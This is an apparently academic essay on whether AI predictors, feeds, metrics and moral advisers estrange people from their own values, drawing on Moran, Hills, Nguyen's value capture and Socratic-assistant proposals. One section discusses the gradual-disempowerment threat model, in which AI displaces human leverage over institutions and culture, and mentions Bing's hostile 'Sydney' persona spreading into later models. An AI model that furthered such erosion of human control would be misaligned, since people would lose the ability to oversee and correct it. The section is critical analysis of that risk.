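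When this connection breaks, she becomes estranged from her own attitude, as in the phobias Moran mentions. A man who is terrified of moths may know that they are harmless. He can report his fear accurately, but only from the evidence, as a doctor could. Moran calls this "attributional" awareness. The man can't avow the fear, because when he considers whether moths are dangerous, he concludes that they aren't. Moran thinks an attitude can even stay fully repressed while the person knows, in this attributional way, that they have it.

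The philosopher Jane Heal objected that factors beyond people's control largely form their minds. Moran agrees that most beliefs don't come from deliberation. He claims only that people can sometimes settle what they think by weighing reasons, and that ordinary argument would be pointless if they couldn't. He also denies that it is always wrong to look at oneself from outside. For example, if a friend asks someone who has been unreliable to take on a burdensome task, he does well to treat his record as evidence of whether he will follow through. *Self-appropriation vs. self-constitution* credits Moran with progress on alienation but questions whether purely individualist premises can explain how people relate to themselves, when racism and commodification distort that relation.

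Moran also concedes that his account applies to desires only with substantial changes, because people can judge a trip to Geneva worth wanting and still not want it. This affects what the account implies about values, which seem to fall somewhere between beliefs and desires. Nadia can weigh reasons and settle what she thinks is worth caring about, but she may still not come to care about it.

### The perfect predictor

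Moran's distinction can support an argument about AI. Suppose that Nadia's widowed father can no longer manage alone, and she has to decide whether to invite him to live with her. She has a program that predicts what she would decide if she thought a question through as carefully as she could, and it has never been wrong. It is similar to the program Dahlia used to predict a patient's wishes, but more powerful. Nadia types in her question, and the program answers "yes" without explanation.

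1. Nadia's question is deliberative. It is about her father, her marriage and her work, and she would answer it by weighing them against each other.
2. The program answers a theoretical question about what Nadia would decide. Its output is evidence about her, and a stranger could use it just as well.
3. The answer to the theoretical question leaves the deliberative one open. After reading "yes", Nadia can still ask whether to invite her father. Her own "yes" would have rested on things like his loneliness, and the prediction doesn't mention them.
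4. Suppose she invites him because of the prediction. If he asks her why, she can say only that it is what she would have decided.
5. Her action therefore fits her values perfectly, but she knows no more than an onlooker about why it does.

A defender of the program can reply that Nadia does have a reason. If she would say yes after careful thought, there are probably good grounds for saying yes, and she can make up her mind on that basis. Moran's account allows this. People who believe it will rain because the forecast says so can avow that belief without trouble. So the argument shows that Nadia doesn't grasp what makes her decision right, not that she has failed to decide. It needs a further premise to explain why this lack of understanding matters.

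People also act on decisions whose reasons they have forgotten. A man who stopped lending money to his brother ten years ago may remember only that he thought hard about it. He is in much the same position as Nadia, and nobody would call him alienated for sticking to his decision. But he once did the thinking behind it, whereas nobody has ever done the thinking behind Nadia's. If she had done it, she might have come to see her father or her marriage differently in the process, as Taylor would expect. Lena's decision in variant B fits her values, but she hasn't worked out why it is right either, so on this view she hasn't yet made it her own. She could still do that by thinking it through afterwards.

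Unlike Nadia's program, most chatbots give reasons. If Nadia weighs the reasons and finds them convincing, she can make the decision hers in the ordinary way. But this depends on how well she weighs them. In his reply to the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear, Moran discusses Lear's patient Mr. A, who finds betrayal everywhere. When Mr. A reflects on whether people have betrayed him, he always finds reasons to think so, because much of life is ambiguous enough to be read that way. He avows his belief sincerely, and doing so helps to keep him from the truth. A chatbot that can argue fluently for almost anything could make it easier for other people to make the same mistake.

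There would be a different problem if the program told Nadia what she valued, for example that she was devoted to her father. Moran discusses a "rakehell", a dissolute man who is ashamed of something he has done. The man decides that his shame shows he is rather a good man, and hopes to feel less ashamed as a result. But his shame was a sign of good character only while it was his settled view of what he had done, and he is now reconsidering that view. Similarly, if Nadia is wondering whether to keep putting her father first, she can't settle it by reading that she is devoted to him, because her devotion is what she is questioning.

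*better than they know themselves* (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that algorithmic knowledge of people can outperform their self-knowledge but remains foreign to their subjectivity. It argues that people's failure to know themselves is essential to being a subject, so someone who knew them perfectly would not really know them. This seems too strong, since a friend who sees through Nadia's self-deceptions surely knows her better for it. The paper also argues that algorithms miss aspects of people's reflexive relation to themselves. This argument is closer to Moran's point, and the example of the friend doesn't count against it.

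### Leuenberger on creating oneself

The program also depends on there already being an answer to what Nadia would choose. Muriel Leuenberger, an ethicist at the University of Zurich, rejects the idea that people's identities are simply there to be discovered. In *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, she responds to Yuval Harari's claim that it will become rational and natural to take the partners, jobs and homes that AI suggests. Like Karlan, she worries that people can't easily check an opaque system, though they can question a friend about his advice.

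Her deeper objection would apply even to a trustworthy system. Like existentialists such as Sartre, she thinks people choose who they are, within limits set by facts such as where they were born, and must take responsibility for that choice. AI can show people facts about themselves, but they have to decide what those facts mean. She regards blindly following AI as a moral failure.

She also predicts that people who always use AI to find music, a career or a political candidate may forget how to do it themselves, a claim that needs evidence. She worries that recommendations "calcify" people by matching who they already are. Someone who moves to a city that makes them unhappy may take up a new hobby there, which would not have happened if a system had steered them away from the city. A profile can also be self-fulfilling, because people who keep seeing content chosen for a certain type of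 person may become that type. Leuenberger (2024), in *Technology, personal information, and identity*, argues that what technologies tell people about their brains, health or the traits their online behaviour suggests can affect who they are as well as who they think they are.

Self-fulfilling profiles weaken the case for trusting an accurate predictor. If Nadia's program had spent years shaping her habits, its forecasts might be perfect only because she had come to fit them. Leuenberger accepts that designers could build recommenders to broaden people's horizons, so calcification is a fault of current designs. Her standard of self-creation is very demanding. A man who takes over his mother's bakery without much thought, and runs it happily for thirty years, doesn't seem to have failed morally.

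### Friends, experts and traditions

Nobody creates their values from nothing, which is a problem for the view that values one has not worked out are not one's own. People take their doctor's word about doses, ask friends which job to accept and grow up in religions that other people founded. Anyone who holds the view has to count all of these people as alienated or explain why they aren't.

Jaeggi's account works well for traditions because whether a practice is someone's own depends on what they do with it rather than where they got it. A woman who keeps the Sabbath because her parents did may have made it her own by arguing about it and adapting it to her household. By the same standard, she could make an AI system's suggestion her own. Relying on experts for facts isn't a problem either, since people can take a doctor's word about a dose and still decide for themselves whether to have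 the treatment. It is harder to say what is wrong with deferring on what is right or what matters. Philosophers have discussed this mainly in connection with moral deference, which means adopting someone else's moral judgement because it is theirs.

In *Moral Testimony* (2013), Hills imagines someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. This person can ask a friend whether animals suffer and discuss the moral question with him, but it seems odd for her simply to take his word that eating meat is wrong. In *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath thinks this oddness creates a difficulty for moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts. People readily defer to experts about empirical facts that aren't obvious, she says in a passage quoted in Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012). If there were moral facts that weren't obvious, deferring about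 them should seem no more peculiar than deferring about geography.

Hills explains the oddity by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can follow an explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, find the reasons when given the conclusion, and do both in similar cases. A friend can give her the knowledge in a sentence, but she has to develop these abilities through practice, as she would to swim. Hills also thinks that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him to acts rightly, but his action has no moral worth.

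This could supply the premise missing from the argument about Nadia. She knows what to do but doesn't understand why, so she couldn't explain her decision to her father or work out what to do if his health changed. It doesn't fit her case exactly, because her decision is partly about what she wants her life to be like, not only about what is right.

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. According to Hills, Howell thinks that users could gain knowledge from the answers and act rightly on them, but that a belief acquired this way may not connect with the person's feelings, motives and other beliefs, as virtue requires. Hills replies that the connections might come later, and that people's own moral intuitions can be just as isolated.

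Sliwa defends deference by pointing out how ordinary it is. In one of her examples, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents, who are richer than hers, for a larger contribution. They don't trust their own judgement because they stand to gain from the answer, so they ask a friend. This seems sensible. Other people may also have had more practice at noticing unfairness, as an experienced doctor has had more practice at reading X-rays. Sliwa thinks the examples that make deference look bad have something else wrong with them. For instance, it is disturbing that a man would need to phone a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save a drowning child.

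David Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, argues that people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so they are sometimes morally required to defer to an expert. He still finds something "fishy" about moral deference, which he explains by the emotions that go with moral judgement. Roughly, people feel compassion or anger about the particular things that make an action good or bad, and they can't respond to those things if they are told only that the action is wrong. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a simpler explanation, that deferring on moral questions is suspicious in the same way as deferring to an equal. If that were the only problem, people would have no reason to mind deferring to an AI system that was clearly a better moral judge than they were.

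Sliwa and Enoch make a strong case that deferring is often the right thing to do, and Hills accepts much of it. She says that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. But she can still say that a person who defers on every moral question is missing something, even if it was sensible to defer each time. This suggests that the view works better as a criticism of habitual deferring than of single decisions like Nadia's. AI makes the habit easier to form, because it can answer forty such questions a day, which few friends would tolerate.

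### Following a better calculator

Bernard Williams raised a similar worry about utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever has the best results overall. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), he imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who could have a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more enthusiastically, so a utilitarian would tell him to take it. Williams thought it was absurd to expect a man to set aside the convictions on which he had built his life whenever doing so would produce better results. He argued that to demand this was "to alienate him in a real sense from his actions" and from their source in his convictions.

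Williams's complaint applies even when the utilitarian calculation gives the right answer. In his other famous example, Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and if he refuses, all twenty will die. Williams was inclined to agree with utilitarians that Jim should shoot, but he objected that their reasoning leaves out the difference between what Jim does and what other people do, and treats Jim as a channel for producing good results.

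Peter Railton replied in "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984). He agreed that looking at everything from a moral theorist's point of view can alienate people. He described John, who takes excellent care of his wife, Anne. When a friend praises him for it, John explains that he is in a special position to know what she needs and that the world would be much worse if people didn't look after those close to them. This might well hurt Anne. But Railton thought John's mistake was to use a standard for judging actions as a method for making decisions. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" wants his life to have good results and knows he would get worse ones if he calculated all the time. Railton's example is Juan, who does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her. Juan would change how he lived only if he came to think he couldn't justify it morally.

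People could use a predictor the way Juan uses his moral theory. Nadia could decide about her father in her own terms, then consult the predictor to check whether guilt or tiredness had distorted her thinking. On Railton's view, this need not alienate her. But if she consulted it before every visit and phone call, she would be more like John.

Part of Williams's objection doesn't apply to Nadia. George has to give up his convictions for the sake of a total that includes everyone's interests, whereas Nadia's program works out what follows from her own convictions. His complaint about the source of the action still applies, since she would be inviting her father because of an output. Railton's reply helps with this only if she has another motive to act from. Juan can do without calculation because he already loves Linda and knows how to treat her. Someone who had asked an assistant how to treat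 every partner since she was fifteen might find it much harder to stop relying on it.

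## The view that institutions and culture run by AI replace people's values

On this view, alienation comes mainly from people's surroundings, so thinking for themselves doesn't protect them from it. A teacher who never asks a chatbot for advice may still work at a school that judges her by an automated rating, apply for jobs through software that screens applicants, and have friends who get their opinions from a feed.

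### Marx on products that rule their makers

Karl Marx gave the classic version of this view in manuscripts from 1844, where he argued that factory workers were alienated in four ways. The things they made belonged to their employer, and the more they made, the more power he had over them. The work wasn't theirs either, since they did it under orders and only to earn a living. It therefore cut them off from what Marx thought was distinctively human, the ability to make things freely and for their own purposes. It also set them against other people, above all their employer.

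In *Capital* (1867), Marx described something similar happening to anyone who lives by buying and selling. Suppose the price of bread falls and a baker has to close her shop. To her the fall seems outside anyone's control, and she may think of price as a property of bread, like weight. But the price results from what farmers, millers, customers and other bakers have done. Marx called this mistake the fetishism of commodities, by analogy with religions in which people attribute powers to things they have made. He thought it was more than a mistake, because prices in a market do determine what people make and whether they have work.

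Much of this carries over to AI. Companies train language models on the writing of enormous numbers of people, and the models then influence what people write next. The popularity of a clip with ten million views depends partly on how much weight a company gave to comments and shares, though it looks as if people simply love the clip. People say "the algorithm" rejected an applicant, much as the baker might say the market closed her shop. This draws attention away from the managers who bought the screening software and the recruiters whose past decisions it was trained on.

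Other parts of the theory fit less well. A factory worker sells her labour to the owner of what she makes, but someone who asks a chatbot about her marriage isn't working for anybody in the ordinary sense. Marx's remedy, common ownership, might not help here, because a publicly owned feed that ranked posts by how long people spent on them would probably affect its users much as a private one does. His theory also relies on the idea of a human essence, which Jaeggi rejects.

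Marx recognized that people can be both alienated and content. In *The Holy Family* (1845), he and Friedrich Engels wrote that property owners were as estranged as workers but felt at ease with it. But Marx is better at explaining how people lose control of what they make than how a particular person comes to care about what the system rewards. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has a theory of the second process.

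### How a number takes over a value

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) opens with a story about a relative of Nguyen's who planned to tour Europe with two old friends and was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. But the friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but the step count was clearer than the alternatives.

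He calls this value capture, and it happens roughly as follows:

1. A person has a value that is rich, subtle or still taking shape. By "fit", for instance, she may mean feeling good in her body and losing the clumsiness that comes from too many hours at a laptop.
2. Her surroundings offer a simplified version of the value, usually a number. A Fitbit presents her steps as a score.
3. The number has an advantage over the richer value. She knows at once whether she has walked 10,000 steps, but not whether she is less clumsy than she was last month. She can also justify a step count to anyone, whereas few people will follow her account of how her body feels.
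4. The number takes over. It becomes her main reason for acting in this part of her life, in exactly the form in which the device supplied it.

Nguyen explains the advantage in private reasoning partly by research on cognitive fluency, or how easily people process information. People more readily believe what they can process easily, even when it is easy only because the font is legible. Numbers are familiar, so people trust them more than they should. Numbers also bring some of the pleasure of games into ordinary life, because players always know their goal and how well they have done. In public, people who share a metric don't have to explain their more unusual passions to each other.

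His main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the *U.S. News & World Report* law school rankings. Before the rankings, some American law schools concentrated on research, some on corporate law and some on serving poor communities, so applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most applicants in the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder read wanted to get into the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked one. Schools that kept to a mission the ranking formula ignored fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, and most gave in.

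Being careful gives limited protection. A law school dean could see exactly what was wrong with the rankings and still have to follow them. It is less clear how many applicants were captured by the rankings and how many were just being prudent, because employers look at rankings too. Nguyen follows Espeland and Sauder in thinking that most applicants cared about rank directly, but confirming this would require knowing whether they would have turned down a lower-ranked school that they liked better and that offered the same job prospects.

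### Using a metric without being captured

People can use a metric without letting it replace their own values. Nguyen imagines wearing a Fitbit for a few months and then asking whether he is happier and whether his body works better. Depending on the answer, he keeps the step target, changes it or drops it, so he still judges the target by his richer idea of health. He also doesn't object to getting values from other people. A friend taught him to love jazz by telling him what she heard in it, and he then developed his own tastes. Capture happens only when someone takes on a value without adapting it.

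It can also happen without the person changing what she says she values. Nguyen describes academics who sincerely say they care about truth and wisdom but judge their own articles by citations and journal rank. He calls this application capture. A researcher who asked these academics about their values would not detect the problem, and they might not detect it by asking themselves.

Nguyen thinks value capture may be harmful because people lose control over the details of their values, because explicit values leave out too much, or because standardised values don't fit particular people. He is undecided about the loss of control and develops the argument about fit. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people learn what to value by trying values out and noticing whether they are engaged or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty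 scale and was miserable. A climber whose values had been captured would have stuck to the scale, but Nguyen began looking for elegant climbs and tried to do them with as much control as he could, and he came home from trips restored.

Nguyen argues that better metrics wouldn't solve this problem, because large institutions need measures that are bad for individuals to live by. In an example he takes from the historian Theodore Porter, people in England once measured land in hides, a hide being as much land as an average family needed to live on. A king who gave each of his soldiers one hide would have treated them fairly. But a hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could say how big it should be. Distant officials needed a unit that was the same everywhere, so they preferred the acre, even though nobody can tell from acreage alone whether a family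 can live on the land.

Nguyen avoids the word "alienation", which he associates with people who are divided against themselves, whereas a captured person can be wholehearted and full of energy. He also points out that a socialist bureaucracy could capture people's values as easily as a capitalist one. A wholehearted person can still be objectively alienated, but only if there is some reason the richer value belongs with her. Nguyen's reason would be that it suits her better, but this doesn't quite show that it is hers, since people's own values can suit them badly. The climber, for example, torments himself over a standard he devised.

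He returned to the subject in a book, *The Score: How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game* (2026). In an interview partly reproduced in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he says that value capture happened to him. He went into philosophy to think about the meaning of life, learned in graduate school which journals and departments ranked highest, and "started writing philosophy that bored me". Eventually he asked himself why he had given up the chance of a well-paid career for this. His story adds to the paper's argument by showing that a captured person can notice and get out. But he noticed because he was miserable, and someone who enjoyed climbing the rankings would not have had that warning.

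On this diagnosis, Lena in variant C is captured if she now accepts the score as given and lets it determine what she wants from work, even though she finds it helpful and would endorse it on reflection. If she sometimes asked whether high-scoring jobs left her glad to go in each morning, and changed the weights when they didn't, she would be using the score without being captured by it.

### AI that answers in words

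Nguyen's paper doesn't discuss AI, and its main examples are scores that users can't adjust. Many AI systems produce such scores, like the match percentage on a dating app. A chatbot differs because it answers in sentences, considers what people tell it and revises its answer if they object. If a woman asks it how to get fit and mentions her stiff back, it may suggest swimming without giving her any numbers.

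Value capture can also happen through words. Nguyen's definition requires an explicit version of a value, which is typically simplified but needn't be a number. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is worn out from looking after his mother, and it replies that he needs to set boundaries. The phrase is easy to remember and to defend to his sister. A few months later he judges every visit by whether it respected his boundaries, although he originally wanted to be a good son without resenting it. The chatbot's advice may have been sensible, but he has let the phrase replace his original aim, as John and Shelley did with their step counts.

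Personalised advice is harder for Nguyen to criticise. He objects to standardised values because they fit people badly, and he chooses not to rest his case on the worth of forming one's own values. If an assistant could tailor a value to a person better than she could herself, his argument would give her no reason to refuse it. He assumes that people know their own circumstances better than any outside source does, which is a safer assumption about a magazine or a ministry than about an assistant that has read ten years of her messages. Even so, the tailoring he describes depends on what it is like to live by a value for a while, and the assistant has to learn that from her. Anyone who thinks that a perfectly tailored value would still be alien needs an argument like Jaeggi's.

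A personalised assistant also talks to millions of other people. Even if each answer suits the person who gets it, the answers together might make people more alike. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People still run the institutions in Nguyen's examples, and an administrator who dislikes a metric can sometimes ignore it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if AI did the administrator's job and most other jobs.

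Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, at least compared with how badly things could go. People achieve some of this on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting, but the researchers think it matters more that these systems can't work without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Marx relied on a similar point when he expected workers to overthrow their employers, who could do nothing without them.

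If AI did most of the work, people would lose this hold over institutions even if nobody set out to take it from them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to states that rely on oil revenue. These states depend less on their citizens' taxes and can keep the support of powerful groups by sharing the money with them, so they have less reason to listen to everyone else. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. The comparison makes the mechanism believable, but it can't show how far the process would go, because even oil states need human police.

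The argument about culture bears most directly on people's values. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing to spread. Until now, all of them have depended on people to do so. Recipes and craft skills spread because they were useful. Harmful ideologies spread too, but those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to material could sustain an idea whether or not it benefited people.

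Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say this did little harm. Sydney spread because users and journalists found it fascinating, so it isn't a case of culture without people.

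Proponents of this view don't expect one system to correct another. Suppose a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living when it no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from AI could also use their money to influence policy and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Proponents also think competition will gradually displace anyone who holds out against AI.

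Because of this last point, a value could disappear without anyone giving it up. Imagine ten local newspapers whose editors all care about accuracy. One replaces its reporters with a system that writes whatever gets the most clicks, and the advertisers move to it. The other nine must copy it or close. After five years, none of the surviving papers checks its facts, though all ten editors may care about accuracy as much as before. Their successors will learn the trade at papers that don't check facts.

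The editors have lost power, which isn't the same as being alienated from their values. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly worried that people will stop getting what they want. In a footnote, they connect this with people's values by observing that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. This is a problem for their definition of alignment, which is the extent to which a system satisfies people's wants. A culture that taught people to want whatever it produced would count as perfectly aligned, even though it is the kind of culture Marcuse criticised. They answer that one can still ask how different cultures affect human welfare. That seems right, but it means judging people's lives by something other than their own preferences.

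### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The rough notes *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accept that culture has so far had to keep people alive and productive, and that AI could remove this requirement, but argue that people would keep their influence. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would own shares and land, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. Humans would therefore still be the main customers for culture. Some products would exploit their weaknesses, as social media feeds already do, but the people who fell for them would visibly do badly and lose status. Others would copy the people who were flourishing.

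This reply works for harms that people recognise in any culture, such as illness and loneliness, but less well for captured values, because culture also influences who seems to be flourishing. Most applicants in Espeland and Sauder's study saw the students at the top-ranked school as the ones doing well. If people copy whoever scores highest, they spread the metric. And customers can keep culture in line with their values only if their tastes don't come from the culture they are buying.

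The notes also argue that the most convincing versions of the scenario either need AI that doesn't do what people want or leave a few people in power. If AI advisers were truthful, presidents and heads of companies would foresee their own loss of power, and there are few enough of them to agree on how to prevent it. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it matters less here, because most people would still live under institutions that didn't need them, whoever was in charge. The notes add that handing decisions to AI might be good if it judged better than people do and wanted what was good for them, though anyone who agrees with Hills about moral understanding will think that something would still be missing.

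Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for a different reason. He thinks they treat technology as the force that drives society, and describe a slide towards disaster in which each change only makes the next one worse and people offer no meaningful opposition. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decide not to walk through. People also act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, fear of AI could change what people do about it long before the feared result arrived.

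Jedlička is right that the scenario contains little conflict, but he overstates the point. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They mention the "antibodies" societies have slowly developed against spam and online propaganda, but think AI will change culture too fast for such learning to keep up. Neither side offers evidence about the relative speeds of cultural change and learning, so it would be unwise to treat the scenario as a forecast. The mechanism could still operate where opposition is weak, such as in a trade with ten small newspapers.

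### Shared standards and better measures

People need shared standards to do things together, though these arguments can make every such standard look like an intrusion. Nguyen once joined colleagues from several humanities departments to protect their subjects from budget cuts. In his slightly fictionalised account, they agreed to push for 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. He would have liked to include creativity, but a changing group of representatives couldn't have tracked it over the years. Nobody imposed these targets on the group. They were crude because many different people had to understand and keep to them.

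Nguyen calls it "value swamping" when targets like these come to dominate the thinking of the people who helped to set them. His solution is to keep different values for different scales, as a federal country leaves some laws to its towns. Cutting carbon emissions requires a shared target, but a family can work out for itself what makes a good Sunday. This is sensible, and it narrows the complaint to the use of such targets in personal choices, as when John and Shelley used their step count to decide whether to have dinner with a friend.

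AI might also make the measures less crude. Nguyen says that large organisations inevitably lose detail with the methods they use at present, but language models are a new method. A university could use one to read what teachers wrote about each of 20,000 applicants, instead of comparing average grades. A government could estimate how much land a family would need in each valley, and so return to a measure like the hide.

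This would help with the complaint that metrics leave out whatever is hard to count. But the university would still have to compare applicants, and teachers would soon learn what kind of comment the model rated highly. A farmer can also measure her own field in acres and object if the official is wrong, which she couldn't do with a computed hide. If she can't check the richer measure, she may find it harder to argue with than a crude one. A step count is easier to ignore because most people can see what it leaves out.

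## The view that AI can bring people closer to their own values

People become estranged from their values without AI too, often in ordinary ways. A man may spend ten years believing he wants a promotion when he really wants his father's approval. He may agree with his colleagues in a meeting and regret it on the way home, or choose a care home for his mother in one afternoon because the hospital needs her bed.

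On the view that AI can bring people closer to their own values, a good AI adviser could show someone a pattern in his decisions that he has missed. He could try out an objection on it before a meeting, with no colleagues there to please, and have it compare inspection reports on forty care homes while he reads one. The adviser could do all this without choosing his values for him. This is a claim about what well-designed systems could do, so examples of bad systems don't refute it, and it supports few conclusions about the systems people already use.

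### Feeds that raise questions

Brown argues that feeds work against people's endorsed desires, but he also thinks they can help people discover those desires. He treats self-understanding as a separate part of authenticity. His unhappy lawyer can't act on her wish to paint until she recognises it, and she may recognise it only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. In another example, a mother asks her brash son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month.

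Brown thinks software can prompt similar questions. He cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. He also imagines Hao, a married man in his forties who has long known he is bisexual but rarely thinks about it. Hao notices that his feed is full of posts aimed at LGBTQ+ people, concludes that his online behaviour must resemble theirs, and begins to want to explore that side of himself. Feeds can reveal things that a person's friends don't know, because they draw on behaviour the person may never mention.

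The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who let algorithms tell them what is in their minds stop making up their own minds. He discusses Amazon's Halo band, which predicts its wearer's emotions from their tone of voice. It would be odd for a wearer to insist that she was angry on the basis of the band's prediction. The objection is close to Moran's argument about avowal, but Doyle accepts that it applies only to people who take the output at face value. Brown replies that Hao and House didn't do this, because their feeds raised a question that they then answered themselves.

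They may still have misunderstood why the system showed them those posts. Hao might live in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many LGBTQ+ residents, and the system might have chosen the posts because of his location. The mistake might do him little harm, since he already knew he was bisexual. It could do more harm to Brown's other character, Farah, a progressive Muslim from a conservative family. When her feed shows posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, she decides that she must be behaving like a conservative and cuts down contact with her relatives. If she saw the posts only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population, she has distanced herself from her family to overcome a trait she may not have.

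A feed can also exaggerate the interests it detects. Hao might have lingered over one video out of curiosity and then seen fifty more like it. He would see them as fifty pieces of evidence about himself, although they all resulted from the same few seconds of viewing.

Brown therefore wants recommendations to come with explanations. If Hao is told that "users like you" enjoyed a post, he also needs to know whether those users behave like him or only live in the same place. The opacity that worried Karlan makes such explanations hard to provide for the most sophisticated systems.

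Brown recognises that giving users more control over their feeds could make discoveries like House's less likely. If she had requested all her own playlists, she would probably never have asked for a sapphic one. He proposes that the system show users how it has grouped them and prompt them to say whether they want more of the same. This would have helped Farah, though some people would find such a message unwelcome, and it could endanger them if a relative saw it. Brown's examples show that a feed can start someone on a useful line of thought, but not how often this happens or how often people are misled as Farah was.

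### An adviser that applies its user's principles

A feed like Hao's can raise a question but gives little help with answering it. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed software that would help people answer such questions. They imagine someone who cares about the environment and wants to throw away a cup. She often chooses the wrong bin, and so falls short of her own standard, because she doesn't know what the cup is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin will go. People can also fall short of their standards when they have the facts. Racist intuitions can distort the judgements of people committed to equality, and people who oppose violence may become aggressive when their blood sugar is low.

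The adviser would work roughly as follows:

1. The user tells it her moral criteria. If she can't state them, it asks what she would think right in various situations and works out a set of rules from her answers.
2. It gathers the facts that matter according to those criteria.
3. It ranks her options by how well they meet the criteria.
4. She decides whether to take the advice.

Giubilini and Savulescu based the design on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary being who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, their adviser would tell people what they ought to do given the principles they hold. A utilitarian and a Catholic could therefore get different advice about the same donation. The designers would add a few limits, for example to stop it from advising people to kill or steal.

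Giubilini and Savulescu answer the charge of outsourcing by pointing out that the user hands over only the research and calculation, while she chooses the principles and makes the final decision. They think the adviser would increase her autonomy by helping her live by her own views. They also expect surprising advice to make people think. For example, a man who enters utilitarian principles might learn that they require him to give most of his income to charity. He could give away a third of it instead, or decide that he isn't a utilitarian. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgements "reflective equilibrium".

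The adviser would be well suited to the problem of the cup, where the user knows her values and lacks only the facts. It would be harder to use when her values conflict, because someone would have to decide how to weigh them, and that is often most of the decision. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that people who want to be good Catholics but don't know which principles apply could use a version set up by Catholic experts. This may be no worse than asking a priest, but the experts would be working out what the user's faith required of her. Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that the adviser might move people towards more objective moral codes and perhaps act as a "persuader". It is hard to see how it could do this while simply applying the principles its user gave it.

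### An assistant that questions its user

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) argue that an adviser of this kind leaves people too passive. Once the user has entered her values, she only has to accept or reject the advice. She doesn't need to understand how it follows from her values, so if the software stopped working, she might decide no better than she did before she had it. She could change her values at any time, but Lara and Deckers doubt that many people would, especially if they thought the software was reliable.

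They propose an assistant modelled on Socrates, who asked people to define virtues such as courage and then showed them what was wrong with their answers. The user would give her own solution first, the assistant would examine it, and she would have the final word. The assistant wouldn't start from a list of values. It would do more than ask questions, however, and Lara and Deckers describe six functions for it. If Lena told it that she had decided to leave her ward, it might help her in these ways:

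- Facts: she says the new hospital has more nurses per patient, and it finds figures that suggest otherwise.
- Concepts: she says that leaving would mean "abandoning" her patients, and it asks what she means, since other nurses would look after them.
- Logic: she argues that everyone who left is happier, and it points out that she has heard only from those who stayed in touch.
- Ethical debate: it sets out the main positions on what professionals owe to the people in their care, and tells her if her own view is far from what most people think.
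- Personal limits: it warns her that she has just worked a night shift and hasn't eaten.
- Carrying out the decision: it helps her plan how to tell her colleagues.

Parts of this idea are quite old. Lara and Deckers describe a teaching program about Dax Cowart, a badly burned accident victim who insisted on his right to stop treatment. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. The program periodically prompted them to decide whether to grant his request, then showed them material that might make them reconsider.

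Lara and Deckers can answer the charge of outsourcing by saying that the user does the deliberating herself, in dialogue with the machine. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI can improve people morally more effectively than human teachers only if it strengthens their capacity to decide reflectively, and that it would fail if it tried to influence their behaviour directly. Either design would have helped Lena in variant A, by bringing her patients back into the decision. But in variant B, Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser could leave her where she is, with a correct answer that she hasn't thought through. The Socratic assistant would make her do the thinking, but that takes time. Few people want a dialogue about a choice as minor as a paper cup, and lack of time is one of the reasons they need an adviser.

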